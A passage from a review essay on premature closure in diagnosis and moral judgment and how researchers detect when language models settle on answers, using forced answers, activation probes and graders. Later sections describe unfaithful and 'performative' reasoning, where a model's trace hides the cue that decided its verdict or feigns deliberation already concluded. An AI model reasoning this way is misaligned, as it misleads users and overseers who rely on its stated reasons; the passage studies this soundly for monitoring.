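| None | 49% | – | 59 | 2 min 59 s |
| Prompt to list alternatives | 53% | 69% | 65 | 3 min 28 s |
| Prompt and checklist with right diagnosis | 75% | 89% | 73 | 3 min 52 s |
| Prompt and checklist without it | 43% | 66% | 68 | 4 min 20 s |

The prompt alone made no significant difference. Students who received only the prompt failed to think of the right diagnosis in 31% of cases. In roughly another 16%, they wrote it down but chose something else, so even a complete list would not have prevented every error.

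Students were much more accurate when they had a checklist that included the correct diagnosis. When the checklist omitted it, they were significantly more confident than students who had no help, and they may have been slightly less accurate, though that difference was not significant. Students who have considered 17 diagnoses and rejected 16 may well feel that they have been thorough, which may make them more dangerous than students who know they are guessing.

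Kämmer and colleagues contrast lists of diagnoses with general checklists, which tell the doctor to pause or consider alternatives and have not substantially reduced errors. Lists of diagnoses don't always help either. *Diagnostic Errors*, a study of trainees in oral and facial surgery, found no significant difference between those who used such a list and those who did not. Another type of specific checklist is for checking a diagnosis the doctor has already made. *Why verifying diagnostic decisions with a checklist can help* summarises earlier experiments in which these checklists reduced errors in reading heart tracings and diagnosing heart valve disease.

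Doctors can now also get outside help from an AI model. In *From Tool to Teammate* by Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), 70 American doctors worked on difficult cases with a version of GPT-4. Some saw its opinion before giving their own, and others only afterwards. Graders scored the doctors' reasoning and next steps as well as their diagnosis. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, while those who saw it second scored 75% before seeing it and 82% after. The overall difference between the two groups was not significant, but those who saw the AI's opinion first did better by 8.9 percentage points on the final diagnosis and next steps alone. This fits the GPs' results, though again only loosely.

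An outside opinion can mislead doctors when it is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. The radiologists saw a single suggested rating, while the GPs saw a list in random order. A single answer may encourage premature closure, because the doctor can adopt it without considering alternatives.

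Doctors misled by a bad suggestion may not recover by thinking about it further. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025) found that an AI model's suggested diagnoses helped less experienced doctors diagnose rare blood diseases. Biased suggestions removed much of that gain, and further analysis by the doctors did not restore it.

### Knowing what separates similar diseases

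A teacher can supply the findings that would identify the right diagnosis instead of the diagnosis itself. Mamede and colleagues took this approach in a 2020 trial of the fuller version of reflection, with 91 second-year residents at eight Brazilian teaching hospitals. In a two-hour exercise, half the residents compared diseases that cause jaundice and the other half compared diseases that cause chronic diarrhoea. Each resident made the lists, marked the findings that fit only one disease, and then checked the work against tables completed by experts.

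A week later, the residents each read about one patient with either hepatitis or inflammatory bowel disease. They then diagnosed six new patients. Three had jaundice and looked like they had hepatitis, and three looked like they had bowel disease, but all six had something else. Having just read about hepatitis could lead a resident to misdiagnose the three jaundiced patients with it.

Residents who had practised on the relevant group of diseases scored 0.40 on the trap cases, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.24 for residents who had practised on the other group (difference 0.16, 95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.27). Those with the relevant practice also gave the tempting wrong diagnosis half as often. The two groups of residents did not differ significantly on the three patients who did not resemble the one they had just read about.

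The design is better than most because both groups did the same exercise, in which they practised listing findings, weighing alternatives and doubting a first answer. One group therefore did better on the trap cases because it had practised with those particular diseases, not because of a general habit of reflection. A score of 0.40 is still low, however, and nobody knows whether the benefit lasts beyond a week.

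In *Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias* (2020), Mamede, Goeijenbier and colleagues set a similar trap for 62 residents in Rotterdam, then tested how well the residents recognised the findings that distinguish the diseases. They split the residents into two halves by score. Across the four trap cases, residents in the more knowledgeable half gave the tempting diagnosis an average of 0.35 times each, compared with 0.97 in the less knowledgeable half. Both halves spent about 79 seconds on each of these cases, so the more knowledgeable residents did not avoid the trap by thinking for longer. The study did not assign knowledge at random, so the halves may have differed in other ways, but the result agrees with the Brazilian trial.

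### Why some remedies work better than others

The remedies that clearly helped gave doctors something specific to the case, such as a possible diagnosis or a finding to look for. General warnings and extra time did little. Structured reflection falls somewhere in between, as a general procedure that makes doctors list details of the case. They can only list what they know, which would explain why residents seem to benefit more reliably than students.

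Checklists may improve diagnosis without reducing premature closure. A list that includes the right answer turns an open question into a multiple-choice one, which is usually easier. The students in Berlin may have done better because they recognised a disease they had forgotten. That is useful to a patient, but forgetting a disease is a different error from premature closure, in which a doctor stops considering it too soon. This objection doesn't apply to the Brazilian trial, because the residents had no list when they took the test.

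It is less clear whether a remedy should come before or after the first diagnosis. The GPs' results favour early help, as does part of the trial with GPT-4. But structured reflection works even though it begins after the doctor has committed to an answer. One difference is that the GPs had to ask for information and might never have asked the crucial question, whereas doctors reflecting on a written case can reread all the information.

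*Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* (2026) argues that the right time for a remedy depends on the fault. A doctor who anchors would benefit from a delay, or from considering several hypotheses at the start. One who weighs evidence unfairly would need to look for evidence against the favoured diagnosis. This is plausible, but the main trials cannot confirm it because they measured accuracy without separating the two faults.

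Reflection is riskier in easy cases, because more of the doctors' first answers are correct and could be changed to wrong ones. The early list of diagnoses seems less sensitive to difficulty. Kostopoulou and colleagues tested it on easy, moderate and difficult cases and found no sign that the benefit depended on difficulty. However, even in their easy cases the correct diagnosis was the less common one, so they did not test the list on patients for whom the obvious diagnosis was correct.

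Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulations. According to *Two decades of diagnostic safety research* (2025), researchers have studied doctors' thinking mainly in experiments. Hartigan and colleagues report that most studies of remedies are small and involve students or residents at a single centre. A written case gives the doctor all the relevant facts. With a real patient, a doctor who has settled on heart failure may never ask whether the patient takes a medicine that suppresses the immune system. Mamede and colleagues think that bias would therefore do more harm in practice than in their trial. A remedy that only improves how doctors weigh the facts in a written case might not help them gather the facts they need from a patient.

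### Predictions for AI models

A language model usually receives a moral dilemma much as a resident receives a written case, with all the facts at once. It also has broad knowledge, which should make it more like a resident than a student. If models close too early for the same reasons as doctors, the trials suggest the following:

1. **General warnings should do little.** An instruction to avoid bias or keep an open mind resembles the seminar and the SLOW tool, and it should change few verdicts.

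2. **Longer reasoning should not be enough.** Residents gained almost nothing from an extra 20 seconds per case. A model that already favours an answer could likewise spend the extra text defending it. Longer traces might even go with worse answers, simply because hard cases produce both.

3. **Supplying alternatives should help more than asking for them.** A model asked for other options in Nadia's case may never think of giving her brother until Sunday to tell their father himself. Or it may list that option and pass over it, as some students did with the right diagnosis. The person who supplies the options can also mislead the model, and a poor list may make it more confident.

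4. **Alternatives should help more before the first verdict than after it.** The evidence from doctors for this is thin, but there is a hint of the same problem in an AI. Everett and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answer. Their transcripts suggest that the doctor's answer influenced it anyway.

5. **Reflection should spoil some good verdicts.** It should help most where a model's first answers are often poor. A test that counts only the verdicts that improved will overstate the benefit.

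6. **The gains should be smaller on moral dilemmas than on diagnoses.** The remedies that worked best drew doctors' attention to a disease they had not considered or a finding whose meaning they had missed. Sometimes a model will overlook a moral consideration in the same way, and then the same remedies should help. But in Nadia's case the promise, the lie and the father's savings are all in plain view, and two people who have noticed all three can still disagree about which matters most.

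## What premature closure could mean for moral judgment

No later event will show whether Nadia should have told her father, so researchers who evaluate moral verdicts need something else to compare them with. Most have used other people's opinions. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, surveyed 69 evaluations of language models' moral abilities. In 52 of these, the researchers compared the models' judgments with a reference answer, which might come from paid online workers or from experts. Snoswell and colleagues object that reasonable people disagree about most complex moral problems, and that combining their judgments can produce an inconsistent result. Suppose three people agree that Nadia should tell her father only if his savings are in real danger and her promise does not cover this situation:

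| Person | Are the savings in danger? | Is this outside the promise? | Should she tell him? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each person is consistent, but the majority accepts both conditions and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. A model that agreed with the majority on every question would contradict itself.

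Researchers can instead examine how someone reached the verdict, as they can with a diagnosis. In moral judgment, premature closure means settling on a verdict and no longer weighing considerations that could still change it. Whether the verdict came too early then depends on what the person or model had yet to consider.

### Do people weigh reasons before they judge?

Haidt (2001) argues in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* that a moral judgment usually begins as an intuition, a sudden sense that something is right or wrong, without any awareness of the steps behind it. Reasoning comes afterwards, often because someone has asked for a justification, and the person then argues like a lawyer defending a client. If Haidt is right, people normally commit to a verdict early on moral questions.

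Haidt still thinks reasoning can change a person's mind. Other people's arguments can do this, mainly by prompting a new intuition. Someone thinking alone can get the same effect by imagining another person's position. Nadia might picture her father learning the truth a year from now and feel differently about her promise. Logic can also override an intuition, but Haidt expects this to be rare and to happen mostly when the intuition is weak. He offers this as a plausible description of how people judge, not as a recommendation.

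His best-known example is a story about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who have sex once while on holiday. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Haidt and two colleagues interviewed 31 students in 2000 about this story and others. When students objected, an interviewer pointed out that nobody was harmed. The share who found the siblings' behaviour acceptable rose only from 20% to 32%. Many people who hear the story end up saying that they can't explain why it is wrong but know that it is. Haidt's team called this moral dumbfounding, stubbornly keeping a moral judgment without reasons to support it.

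The students kept their verdict after their reasons had gone, which looks like premature closure, but Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, suspected that the students did not believe the story. The researchers asked 24 students to rate parts of it from 0 (not believable) to 100. The claim that the siblings' relationship would not suffer averaged 25, and the claim that there would be no bad consequences averaged 20.

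They then ran a similar interview with 28 other students, of whom 21 disapproved of the siblings' behaviour. The interviewer told 19 of these that no harm had occurred or would occur, and none of them changed their verdict. They did withdraw most of the reasons they had given, and 15 of the 21 chose a statement saying that they had no strong reason but felt it was wrong. These are the usual signs of dumbfounding, yet all 21 also said they could not believe that there would be no bad consequences. When the interviewer pointed out the inconsistency, most explained that they had felt pressured or had thought they were supposed to assume that no harm was done, so they had stopped giving reasons they still held.

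In a third study, with 53 students, only 14 both accepted the story as harmless and thought that harmless acts are not wrong. Four of these 14 had disapproved of the siblings. In interviews, one changed her verdict, one changed her principle, and one said he had only been reporting what society thinks. Only the fourth kept his verdict with nothing to support it.

*Reasons or rationalizations* (2020) replies to Royzman and colleagues, mainly by objecting that people can endorse a reason without having based their judgment on it. A student may feel that incest is wrong and conclude from this that it must do harm. Royzman and colleagues accept that some of their students may have done this. McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2017), in *Searching for moral dumbfounding*, used stricter measures than the original interviews and still found some dumbfounding. In two computer-based studies, 20% and 16%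 of participants admitted to having no reason for their judgment. The figures rose to 32% and 24% when the researchers also counted people who merely declared the act wrong. That wider count is doubtful, because all six students who made such declarations to Royzman's team could expand them into a rule against incest when asked. Some people probably hold moral verdicts without reasons, but far fewer than the original interviews suggested.

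Paxton, Ungar and Greene (2012) tested whether reasoning can change a verdict on such a case. They gave people a strong or a weak argument defending the siblings and varied how long they had to think about it. The strong argument was more persuasive than the weak one, but only when people had extra time. This resembles the results for doctors, who gained little from extra time unless they had something new to think about.

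Reflection can push people in different directions. In another of the 2012 experiments, people first worked through short puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. They then gave more utilitarian verdicts, which favour the best overall outcome. Kara-Yakoubian (2025), in *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas*, reports a different effect in three experiments by Nyx Ng, Dillon Luke and Bertram Gawronski. The experiments had 165, 249 and 503 participants, who each judged 48 dilemmas. The researchers used a statistical model to separate how much people's verdicts depended on consequences, on moral norms such as "do not lie", and on a general preference for acting or doing nothing.

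In all three experiments, people who had to think about their reasons were more sensitive to norms than people who had to rely on intuition. Thinking carefully about one's intuitions did not have this effect, and time spent did not explain the difference. Sensitivity to consequences rose in only one experiment. A committed utilitarian might therefore say that reflection had made some of these verdicts worse. The fact that a verdict changes on reflection doesn't by itself mean it was reached too early.

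In 1996 the psychologists Arie Kruglanski and Donna Webster proposed that people stop deliberating early because they sometimes want a definite answer, whatever it is, more than they want to remain uncertain. Before they form an opinion, this desire leads them to "seize" on the first information that could settle the question. Afterward, it leads them to "freeze", keeping their opinion and neglecting what they learn later. Time pressure and tiredness strengthen the desire, while expecting to have to justify the judgment can weaken it. A language model doesn't get tired, but its verdicts could still show either pattern, by relying too heavily on early information or neglecting what comes later.

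### Four standards that need no right answer

Researchers can look for premature closure in a moral verdict, without deciding which verdict is right, by using four standards:

1. The verdict changes when someone adds a relevant fact.
2. It stays the same when someone changes an irrelevant one.
3. The reasoning covers the main considerations.
4. The person or model notices when important information is missing.

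Past research has used these standards unevenly. Of the 69 evaluations that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed, 28 tested whether verdicts were consistent, 23 tested in some way whether models picked out the facts that mattered, and only three tested whether models could tell that they needed more information.

Adding a relevant fact is a direct way to test for freezing. Suppose a model advises Nadia to tell her father, and she then mentions that her brother has arranged to tell him on Sunday. If the model repeats its advice without considering this, it may have closed too early. But the new fact may not be decisive. If her father is about to pay a year's rent tomorrow, for example, the advice should stand. A model can also change its verdict for a bad reason, such as treating any new detail as a hint that the user wants a different answer.

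A better test varies when the model is given the fact. One group of runs would include the brother's plan from the start, and another would mention it only after the model had given a verdict. Both groups end up with the same facts, so a reasoner that weighed them all should reach the same conclusion, as Norman's Bayesian program would in a medical case. If the first group usually ended with "wait until Sunday" and the second with "tell him", the early verdict would be the likely cause of the difference. The test needs many runs because a model can give different answers to the same question.

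Changing an irrelevant fact instead tests whether something other than the moral content affects the verdict. It does if the verdict flips when Nadia is renamed Sofia. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which rewording a case reversed models' verdicts without changing its moral content. But stability alone is weak evidence of good judgment. A model that always recommended telling the truth would pass every test of this kind while ignoring all other considerations. People can also disagree about which facts are irrelevant. If the case gave Nadia a stepfather instead of a father, some would think she owed him less.

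### How MoReBench grades considerations

*MOREBENCH* is the largest attempt to check whether models cover the main considerations. For each of its 1,000 cases, an expert wrote at least 20 criteria that good reasoning should meet or avoid, and a second expert reviewed them. Each criterion has a weight from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important). A language model checks each reasoning trace against every criterion. A trace that meets all the positive criteria and none of the negative ones scores 100, and a trace that meets all the negative criteria and none of the positive ones scores 0.

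In one case, the leader of a Himalayan research expedition must decide what to do when Alex, the strongest climber, shows early signs of altitude sickness. If the team turns back, it will lose data that might help doctors treat people who are short of oxygen. A trace gains credit if it mentions that a sick climber could also threaten the research, or that the others may be in danger if even Alex is affected. It loses credit if it recommends leaving Alex behind with a colleague or claims that one option is always right.

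The researchers tested 14 models from 2025. On average, the models' reasoning traces satisfied 81% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice, 53% of those about identifying relevant considerations, and 48% of those about weighing the considerations against each other. Coverage of considerations ranged from 32% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to 69% for two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models. In a case about using AI in mental health care, another Gemini model failed to consider the patients. Scores were almost unrelated to how well the models did on tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge.

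By this measure, the models often left out things that experts thought a good trace should include. This could be a sign of premature closure, but it could also have other explanations. In several model families a smaller model scored higher than the largest one, and the researchers suggest that larger models can take a consideration into account without writing it down. The traces from closed models were mostly summaries, which may omit parts of the reasoning. Even the experts' careful reasoning earned only a little over half marks, so a model can miss many criteria and still reason fairly well.

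A high score would not rule out premature closure either, because the criteria don't cover the order of the reasoning. The two traces about Nadia would get similar marks, although one starts with the verdict. A model could mention every consideration on the experts' list when none of them could still change its verdict.

### Noticing what nobody has pointed out

Most test cases make it easy to see what matters, because someone has already chosen the relevant facts, left out the rest and ended with a moral question. A doctor tested this way would receive a list of the important findings and never have to examine the patient. Snoswell and colleagues found that only one of the 69 evaluations required models to pick out the moral issues from a raw stream of information.

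Kilov and colleagues tried to make the task harder. They asked six language models and a group of ordinary people to identify the morally relevant features of a case, weigh them, explain why they mattered, reach a conclusion and say what else they would want to know. Another group of about 590 people then compared pairs of answers without being told which came from a model. The researchers turned these choices into a score *β* for each model, with the score for ordinary people set at zero. The chance that a judge prefers answer *i* to answer *j* is

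$$P(i \text{ preferred to } j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_i-\beta_j)}}$$

A score of 0.33 therefore means that judges would prefer the model's answer to the human one about 58% of the time. The first experiment used 12 published cases. For the second, the researchers started with stories that had never been published and had GPT-4o remove the morally loaded language. The table shows how often judges would prefer each model to ordinary people at identifying the relevant features:

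| Model | Published cases | New cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No significant difference |
| o1 | 56% | No significant difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No significant difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Four of the six models beat people on the published cases, but none did on the new ones, where three did worse than people. Kilov and colleagues conclude that tests with neatly prepared cases overestimate models' moral abilities. The results suggest this, but the two experiments differed in several ways at once. They used different judges, and the models may have seen the published cases during training. Most of the differences in the results are also small, and the human answers were the best of several for each case. All six models are old, and o1 was the only one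 built to write a chain of thought before every answer.

Even in the harder cases, the instructions gave the models some help by telling them to look for morally relevant features, which real users may not do. Nadia might ask only how to keep a conversation with her father from turning into a row, and never mention that he is paying for a degree her brother has abandoned. A model that went straight to tips on staying calm would miss the dilemma.

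The same problem affects the evidence on missing information. In the first experiment, four of the models were better than people at naming further facts that would help, and one of them did notably well in the second. But the researchers had asked for those facts. A model may be able to list missing facts when asked and still give advice without asking a single question. A long list also shows little, since a model can produce one for any case. A question is useful if its answer could change the advice, such as whether Nadia's brother already plans to tell their father.

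### Fast verdicts in plain cases

A quick verdict can come from skill, as when a physician acts on a reliable sign in a heart tracing. Kilov and colleagues make a similar point about everyday morality. Someone who comes across an injured person in the street sees at once that the injury matters and the day of the week does not. The philosopher Lacewing discusses how intuitions could develop into moral expertise. If they can, a person who answers immediately may be drawing on years of experience.

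There are also cases so plain that deliberation would add nothing, such as Plato's case of whether to return a weapon to an owner who has gone mad. A model that reached its verdict on that case before writing a word would have done nothing wrong. A study made up of such cases could therefore find a lot of early commitment without finding any premature closure.

But skill is harder to establish in ethics than in medicine. Doctors often find out whether they were right and can learn from it, while moral advisors seldom get such clear feedback. In the second experiment by Kilov and colleagues, professional philosophers did no better than ordinary people on any of the five tasks, although only nine philosophers took part and the judges were not experts. A language model does get feedback in training, but on open moral questions it may come from another model's opinion of the answer, which could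 teach it to recognise what sounds right.

The standards can help separate skill from habit. Suppose the weapon's owner is sane and wants it back to go hunting. Someone with good moral judgment would immediately say "return it", while someone who had only learned to refuse requests for weapons would refuse. Both answer quickly, but only the skilled person's answer depends on the fact that matters. Researchers could therefore test fast verdicts with pairs of clear cases that differ in one decisive fact.

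Still, it isn't safe to trust a first impression just because a case seems plain. The doctors treating the woman with tuberculosis were confident that she had heart failure, so they saw no reason to look further. If a model skips deliberation whenever a case looks easy, it is also relying on its first impression to choose which cases get a second look.

### Never settling

A model can also fail by never reaching a verdict. *MOREBENCH* found that Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 often gave a detached analysis and recommended a "nuanced compromise" without saying what to do. They apparently identified about as many considerations as GPT-5 but made less use of them. The two models satisfied 53% and 58% of the criteria for identifying considerations, compared with 56% for GPT-5, but only 32% and 39% of the criteria for helping the user through the dilemma, compared with 68% for GPT-5.

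The grading does little to discourage this. In the Himalayan case, the criteria that depend on reaching a conclusion are worth 8 of the 51 points. A trace could set out every consideration, avoid the two serious errors, never say whether to climb or turn back, and still earn the other 43. An indecisive model could also do well on two of the other standards, because it would have no verdict to flip when an irrelevant fact changed and it could always ask for more information.

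Sometimes it is right to leave a question open. The instructions for *MOREBENCH* allow some answers to end by explaining the trade-offs between several valid options, especially when the model is advising the person who will decide. But Nadia's father has just asked her a question, and if a model tells her only that both sides have strong arguments, she will probably say nothing. That would keep her brother's secret for now and cost her father another month's rent. She has thought long enough when nothing she could still learn or consider that evening is likely to change her answer, or when waiting would be worse than risking a mistake.

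## How to tell when a model has settled on an answer

A model's own account of when it settled on a verdict may not be accurate, so researchers use three other methods. They cut the reasoning short and prompt for an answer, read the model's internal activations, or have someone grade the reasoning trace. These methods measure different things and can give different results for the same trace.

### Forced early answers, probes and graders

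A researcher can force an early answer by cutting the trace at some point, adding a phrase such as "the final answer is", and letting the model complete it. Suppose someone cuts the careful trace about Nadia after two sentences, before it mentions the father's savings. If the model answers "tell him" in nine runs out of ten, it did not need the written sentences about the savings to reach that verdict. Lanham and colleagues used this method in 2023, along with other changes to the trace, and found that the written reasoning often had little influence on the answer.

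The method shows what the model would answer if it had to stop there. It doesn't prove that the model had already chosen that answer, because the demand for an answer makes the model work one out.

To build an activation probe, a researcher runs the model on many questions, records its internal numbers at a chosen point, and trains a small classifier to predict each final answer from those numbers. Researchers usually score the probe on new questions by its AUC, the probability that the probe ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

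A probe's high score shows that the model's internal numbers contain information about the coming answer. But a probe can predict a decision that the model has not yet made, just as a close friend might predict Nadia's choice while she is still making up her mind. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* adds that a probe may be detecting an option that the trace is about to mention, whether or not the model chooses it. A failed probe is also weak evidence, since its training may have gone wrong. To test whether the signal affects the answer, researchers change the internal numbers and check whether the answer changes, a method called steering.

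Graders, usually other language models, judge only the text. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) defines early commitment in moral traces for its grader. The grader ignores any opening summary of the story, divides the remaining analysis into thirds, and checks whether a verdict appears in the first third, before the model has examined the other side. The blunt trace about Nadia would count as early commitment and the careful one would not, regardless of what was happening inside the model.

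Some graders go further and judge whether the reasoning looks reverse-engineered from the answer. In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o label 15,282 traces from 15 small models for this, among other things. Three other AI judges agreed with 84% to 89% of its labels on a sample, but much of that agreement would happen by chance. GPT-4o also saw the correct answer to each question, which may have made it harsher on traces that reached a wrong answer, just as experts find more biases in a case when the diagnosis was wrong. The traces it labelled as rationalizations expressed doubt more often than the sound ones, so a hesitant tone is poor evidence that the model was still undecided.

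Length limits can also distort the results. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) tested a model on a puzzle about getting to a car wash, where the tempting wrong answer is to walk, which leaves the car at home. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, reasoning seemed to help the model avoid such answers. But 31 of the 35 traces that had apparently not committed to an answer had hit the limit. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, the benefit disappeared.

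### Early commitment is not unfaithfulness

Early commitment is about when the answer became fixed, while faithfulness is about whether the trace reflects what produced the answer. A model can have a problem with either one without having a problem with the other.

Suppose a model considering Plato's case of the borrowed weapon says "don't return it" every time it is made to answer before reasoning. In its reasoning trace, it then explains that the owner has gone mad and could hurt someone. If the owner is sane, the same model says "return it". The model settled on its answer early, but the reason it gives is the one that determined that answer.

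Now suppose Nadia mentions that a friend thinks honesty is always best. The model's forced answers alternate between "tell him" and "keep the promise" until near the end of the trace, when they settle on "tell him." The reasoning in the trace is about the father's savings. When a researcher removes the friend's remark and runs the case again, the model usually recommends keeping the promise. The model committed late, but its trace left out the remark that decided the verdict. Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that hints such as a suggested answer can bias models without appearing in their reasoning.

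A trace can also give the model's real reasons but misrepresent when it settled on an answer. Boppana and colleagues describe a multiple-choice question about the meaning of the term "New World Order". DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and then went through all four options three times, although a probe predicted the model's answer with over 90% confidence from the start. They call this performative reasoning and treat it as a kind of unfaithfulness. People who take moral advice from a model mainly need its real reasons, but people who monitor models for hidden decisions also need to know when those decisions were made.

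### Eleven checkpoints

Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, measured early commitment by forcing models to answer partway through their reasoning. They cut each reasoning trace at eleven checkpoints, from 0% (before the first word) to 100%, and sampled several answers at each. The model's confidence at a checkpoint is the share of those answers that match its answer after the full trace, whether or not that final answer is correct. The eleven shares form a confidence trajectory.

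To classify a trajectory, they calculated its Spearman correlation with the order of the checkpoints. This means ranking the shares from lowest (1) to highest (11) and comparing each rank with its position in the trace. If *d* is the difference between the two and no shares are tied, then

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1-\frac{\sum d^2}{220}\quad\text{for } n=11$$

A trajectory that rises at every step scores 1, and one with no trend scores about 0. Below 0.4, Gai and colleagues call the trace prematurely confident. Here are two invented trajectories:

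| Checkpoint | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual: confidence (%) | 10 | 15 | 25 | 20 | 40 | 55 | 50 | 70 | 85 | 95 | 100 |
| Gradual: rank | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 6 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
| Early: confidence (%) | 93 | 96 | 92 | 97 | 95 | 91 | 98 | 94 | 90 | 99 | 100 |
| Early: rank | 4 | 7 | 3 | 8 | 6 | 2 | 9 | 5 | 1 | 10 | 11 |

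In the gradual trajectory, four ranks are off by one, so the squared differences add up to 4 and ρ is 0.98. In the early trajectory, the squared differences add up to 144 and ρ is 0.35, just below the threshold.

Because the calculation uses only the ranks, it can misclassify a trace. If each of the first ten values in the early trajectory were 80 points lower, the ranks would stay the same and the trace would still count as prematurely confident, even though the model would then settle on its answer only in the last tenth of the text. A trajectory that stays at 100% throughout has no ranking, so it needs a separate rule.

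Gai and colleagues tried a second score, which adds points for confidence at early checkpoints and subtracts them at late ones. It is −0.03 for the early trajectory, −0.64 for the gradual one and −0.43 for the version that settles at the end, so it does distinguish them. With cut-offs fitted to each set of questions, the two scores classified at least 88% of traces the same way, so cases like the invented late one are probably a minority.

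A flat, high trajectory is harder to interpret. When a model is asked for the capital of France, every forced answer will be "Paris" from the first checkpoint to the last, and nothing in the reasoning could reasonably have changed that. A model that settles on a bad first guess and never reconsiders would produce the same trajectory. The measure can show that the reasoning did not change the answer, but not whether it should have.

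### Do early answers come with worse reasoning?

Gai and colleagues tried to find out by comparing the quality of the reasoning. They collected traces from two models with 32 billion adjustable numbers each, one of them a reasoning model. Another AI model, o3-mini, broke each trace into single statements and checked every one against the question and the earlier statements. The table gives the average number of flaws per trace:

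| Question set | Type of question | Prematurely confident | Gradually confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSQA | Everyday common sense | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 2.78 | 2.50 |
| LSAT | Logic from a law school admission test | 5.84 | 4.36 |
| MuSR | Mysteries and puzzles told as long stories | 1.14 | 1.05 |

Prematurely confident traces had more flaws on all four sets, but the difference was proportionally large only on the common-sense questions. On MuSR, the difference was so small that it reversed at some other thresholds. Wrong answers do not explain the whole pattern. Among common-sense questions that the models got right, 10% of prematurely confident traces had a flaw, compared with 4.8% of other traces.

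The results depend partly on the grader. With o3-mini as grader, 40% of prematurely confident traces on the common-sense questions had at least one flaw, compared with 16% of the rest. With DeepSeek-R1, the figures were 30% and 20%.

The most common flaw was a final answer that contradicted the reasoning before it, but one of Gai and colleagues' examples is doubtful. In it, the model had to pick the idea that James, who thinks of criminal justice as a computer program, might *not* like. The model wrote that he would probably favour a "control model" and then answered "manual". Gai and colleagues count this as a contradiction, but if James would favour the control model, that is a reason not to choose it, so the answer fits the reasoning as quoted. At every checkpoint, at least 92% of the forced answers agreed with the final one, so this may be an easy question that the model answered sensibly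 at once.

The comparison also shows only a correlation. Something else about a question or a trace could produce both a flat trajectory and poor reasoning. Gai and colleagues then trained models to build up confidence gradually, which is a stronger test of cause and effect.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, excluded easy questions, which a model could answer correctly without reasoning. For the remaining questions, they made the model give an answer after each sentence of its reasoning trace. The model's confidence typically jumped in a single step, on average nearer the middle of the trace than the end. One of Google's Gemma models often settled after 13% to 23% of the text, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took 43% to 68%.

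They then corrupted some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's solutions to competition mathematics problems. Changing a fifth of the numbers before the jump left the answer intact in only 61% of runs, compared with 95% when the changes came after it. So the answer depended much more on the early text than on the later text, which often included rechecking. But the comparison is biased towards that conclusion, because the model could still rely on the intact early reasoning when the later part was corrupted. When half the later numbers were wrong, the answer changed in 28% of runs.

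This filter would not work for Nadia's case because it requires knowing which early answers are correct. Without knowing that, a researcher can't tell a sound first judgment from a premature one.

### Easy recall and hard problems

Boppana and colleagues used all three methods on the same traces from two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. The models answered general-knowledge exam questions from MMLU and 198 difficult science questions from GPQA. The grader read each trace up to a certain point and recorded which answer the model had committed to by then, if any.

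The grader lagged behind the other two methods on the general-knowledge questions. To measure the gap, the researchers compared how quickly the probe's and the grader's accuracy rose over the trace. A difference near zero means the text revealed the answer about as fast as the internal numbers did. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on the general-knowledge questions and 0.012 on the science questions. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so its text still lagged on the hard science questions.

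In some of the general-knowledge traces, the model did change its answer. One question was what a line of code would print in Python 3. DeepSeek-R1 at first leaned towards the answer for Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90% as it went through the options. At step 38, it identified the difference between the versions, and the text and the probe both switched to a new answer.

Traces in which the probe was at least 90% confident throughout had about half as many reconsiderations, sudden realisations and reversals per step as the others. Boppana and colleagues take this as a sign that such moments are usually genuine. But they found no reliable link between when doubts appeared in a trace and when the model's internal confidence shifted. Scalena and colleagues found a lot of hedging after the answer had stopped changing. A trace with many second thoughts may well come from a less certain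 model, even if a particular "wait" in it changes nothing.

Larger models seem to settle earlier. When probes were applied at the start of the reasoning in DeepSeek-R1 models of different sizes, they predicted the answer more accurately in the larger models. Gai and colleagues also found more premature confidence in larger models. The simplest explanation is that larger models know more, so more questions are easy for them.

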